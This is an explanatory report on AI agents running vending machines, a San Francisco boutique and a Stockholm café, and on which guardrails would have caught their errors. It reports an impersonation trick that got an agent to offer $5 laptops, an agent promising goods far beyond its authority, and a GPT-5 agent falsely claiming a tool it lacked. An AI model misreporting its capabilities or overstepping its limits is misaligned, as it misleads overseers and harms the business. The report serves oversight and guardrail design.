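People caught several of the remaining mistakes. One employee suggested that the shop agree on January's onion price in advance, and both agents were ready to sign. Their draft covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, a total of $260. Another employee then told the agents that an American law from 1958 bans such contracts for onions.

Almost any spending cap would let a $260 contract through, and few managers would think to put onion futures on a list of forbidden deals. It would be safer to list what the agent may do, such as buying goods for stock from approved suppliers, and send everything else to a person.

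### Laptops for five dollars

Andon Labs ran similar machines at several companies, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven of these machines, with total sales of over $14,000. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. At least one of the agents used the name of Anthropic's shop, so this report and Anthropic's overlap and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

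In one incident, the agents could see only the display names of people who wrote to them on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Some users copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to complete each purchase. This is the clearest case of approval preventing a loss, and one of the few with a well-established cause, since Andon Labs could trace the failure to the missing user identity.

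The approval step covered purchases but not promises to customers. An agent announced a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, and offered one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It later calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 of revenue. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. After someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders. Ordinary code that limited the value of promises would have stopped the sale without anyone having to question it.

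Another agent, which used GPT-5, falsely claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping basket and then waited for a person to press the final button. It repeated the claim through several questions and added technical details. A manager who wants to know which limits apply to an agent should therefore check its permissions in the software rather than ask the agent.

Andon Labs also describes an escalation that nobody answered. Customers wanted refunds, which only staff could handle, and for a while no one from Andon Labs replied. The agent wrote increasingly alarmed messages about the collapse of its "empire" and created many useless notes and tasks. A deadline and a default action, such as telling customers that refunds would follow the next morning, might have prevented this.

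Andon Labs monitored the agents with other language models that read short stretches of each agent's messages. These monitors could detect obvious misbehaviour but often couldn't verify a claim, because the evidence was outside the stretch they were reading. The company therefore also searched longer records afterwards.

### A boutique with a budget

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), the only conditions were that Luna spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and chose nearly all the stock. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes two imitation Connect Four sets, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles.

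A limit on total spending takes effect late, as in the Beer Game simulations, and doesn't affect what the agent buys. It would be cheaper to let the agent order a few of each product and reorder only what sells. Odd stock isn't proof of a mistake, though, since reporters might have praised Luna's selection if customers had bought the candles.

Reports differ on how much people supervised Luna. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, told Fortune (2026) that businesses like Luna's store have no human decision-makers. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) quotes the founders saying they are "monitoring every interaction". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from SFGate, a local news site, who found that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. If those decisions included stock orders, whoever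 approved the candle order shares the blame for it.

Employees corrected Luna day to day. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that one of them, Kaia Rivera, said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things.

The cost is uncertain too. Entrepreneur reported in August that Luna was down $62,000, which would leave $38,000. In September, the SFGate reporter wrote that $60,000 was left. One of them may have confused the loss with the balance, or they may have counted different expenses. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If Luna's account pays it, rent rather than stock would explain most of a $40,000 loss. Andon Labs plans to continue the experiment for the full three years of the lease.

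### The café with too many napkins and no pastries

Andon Labs also set up a café in Stockholm in 2026, where an agent called Mona orders the supplies and human baristas make the coffee. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first week. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the baristas thought they would explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

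The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) adds 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves to the list. Even if 30 customers a day used two napkins each, 6,000 would last 100 days. Mona sometimes ordered far too much bread, and on other days missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Petersson thinks the ordering problems are probably due to Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a language model can take into account at once. Mona could have repeated orders because earlier ones had dropped out of the window. This hardly explains the eggs, since no record of past orders was needed to tell that there was no stove. In the simulated vending-machine test, failures also weren't clearly connected to how full the model's memory was. Whatever the cause, ordinary ordering software avoids repeated orders by counting goods on order, and a simple timer can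 send the bread order before the deadline.

The baristas noticed the errors quickly, but usually only when the goods arrived. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* quotes one barista who worried about every delivery because he never really knew what Mona had ordered. Andon Labs could have sent the baristas each order an hour before the supplier's deadline, and anyone who works in the kitchen would have stopped the egg order.

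ynet also reports that Mona spent about $38,000 in the first months, against revenue of $9,000, while it ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The report doesn't break down the spending, and napkins and canned tomatoes can't account for much of a $29,000 gap. Andon Labs then switched Mona to GPT-5.5, which cut back the excessive orders.

Later, Mona ordered too little. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), it stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food altogether after unsold pastries went to waste in the summer. In November, the only food left was a packaged chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista said groups came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

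Some waste is part of selling fresh food. In the earlier bakery example, the most profitable order leaves about 28 of 75 rolls unsold on an average day. An agent that treats all waste as failure will order nothing. A minimum order for a few basic products would prevent this, as would an alert when the agent stops ordering a whole category.

Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days in November. On many of those days, running the language model cost at least as much as the café took in. The lack of food probably contributed, and the weather, the location and the fading novelty may have too. The change of model may not explain the whole reversal, because the season also changed. An ordinary café owner would have phoned the bakery, but Andon Labs may have left the mistake alone on purpose,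 since it runs these businesses to find out what agents do.

### Which guardrail would have helped

| Case | Where the main fault lay | Who noticed | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nike | Forecast or its set-up (disputed) | Not reported | Comparing plans with retailers' orders |
| Target Canada | Product data, then incentives | A small group of employees | A record of every switch-off, and shelf counts |
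| Project Vend, first phase | Pricing, mainly | Staff, who were also customers | A block on sales below cost |
| Project Vend, second phase | A reviewer with the same blind spots | Staff | A list of permitted kinds of deal |
| Andon Labs' machines | Unverified identity, unlimited promises | Staff and customers | Verified user identities and a cap on promises |
| Andon Market | Choice of stock, with unclear oversight | Employees and reporters | Small first orders |
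| Stockholm café | Missing facts about the café, then a wrong aim | Baristas | Showing orders to baristas, and minimum orders |

A spending cap on single orders would have done little in most of these cases. It would probably have held the MacBook and Cybertruck orders, but the existing controls had already stopped them. The onion contract was cheap, the metal cubes were within the stock limit, and at Target Canada the harmful decision was to order nothing. A cap on each style might have helped Nike, but only if it was based on retailers' orders rather than the faulty forecast.

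The right guardrail is easy to find when the outcome is known. Before adopting one, a company should apply it to a few months of past orders and count how many good orders it would have held. For example, a check for food that the café can't cook needs a list of equipment that somebody keeps up to date. Otherwise, it will eventually block an order for eggs because the café's new stove isn't on the list.

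People who could see the goods or talk to the agent caught most of the errors in the shops, though few of these people were formally assigned to review orders. A company that replaces store staff with a central review team may therefore lose oversight that it never wrote down. To keep it, the company could give staff a simple way to report a strange delivery and make sure somebody acts on the report before the next order.

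Manual workarounds were easier at the small scale. When Mona missed the bread order, the baristas could buy pastries at a supermarket. Target Canada couldn't supply 133 stores that way, and checking the shelves by hand was slow and unreliable, which is a good reason to keep a simple automatic rule as a backup.

These cases all concern stock, production or sales, so they give no direct evidence about rerouting. The false employee profile is still a useful warning, since software that changes a delivery address because a message comes from a familiar name could send a container to a thief at little extra transport cost.

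### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of decisions, and almost nobody publishes the number of decisions. Suppose one chain has ten publicly known failures in 10 million automatic orders, and another has two in 10,000. The second chain has fewer known failures, but its failure rate is 200 times as high. For the cases above, even the number of orders is unknown.

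The number of failures is no more reliable, because companies choose what to disclose. If ordinary retailers reveal one ordering failure in 100 and Andon Labs reveals all of them, ten known cases from each would mean 1,000 failures at the retailers and ten at Andon Labs. This openness makes LLM agents look worse than older software whose failures go undisclosed. Andon Labs' users also tried to trick the agents, often several times a day at each site, which an ordinary shop's customers have less reason to do. On the other hand, staff regularly stepped in and prevented some failures.

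Andon Labs' interests have also changed. In September 2026, it announced Pion, a platform on which other people can have agents run their businesses. Publishing failures benefits a company that studies them, but selling the agents may give it a reason to prefer publishing successes.

News coverage favours errors that are funny or enormous. The 6,000 napkins made headlines around the world, although napkins are cheap and keep for years. A missed bread order makes a duller story, although it loses sales the same day. A wrong lead time that costs each of 500 stores €2 a night adds up to €365,000 a year, but it is duller still, and quite possibly nobody in the company or the press will notice it.

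Another problem with incident databases is that they classify events by harm to people or their rights. *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), deals mainly with how Mona treats the baristas. It mentions the ordering only as part of the café's "operational inefficiencies". The entry's AI-generated text is also inconsistent, since it states that no direct harm has occurred but then justifies the classification with violations of labour rights.

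The monitor has one entry for a café where Mona made many separate ordering mistakes. Another database might have a separate entry for each news article or wrong order, making its total several times as high. A yearly rise in such totals could mean that ordering software is getting worse, more companies are using it, or reporters are paying more attention to it.
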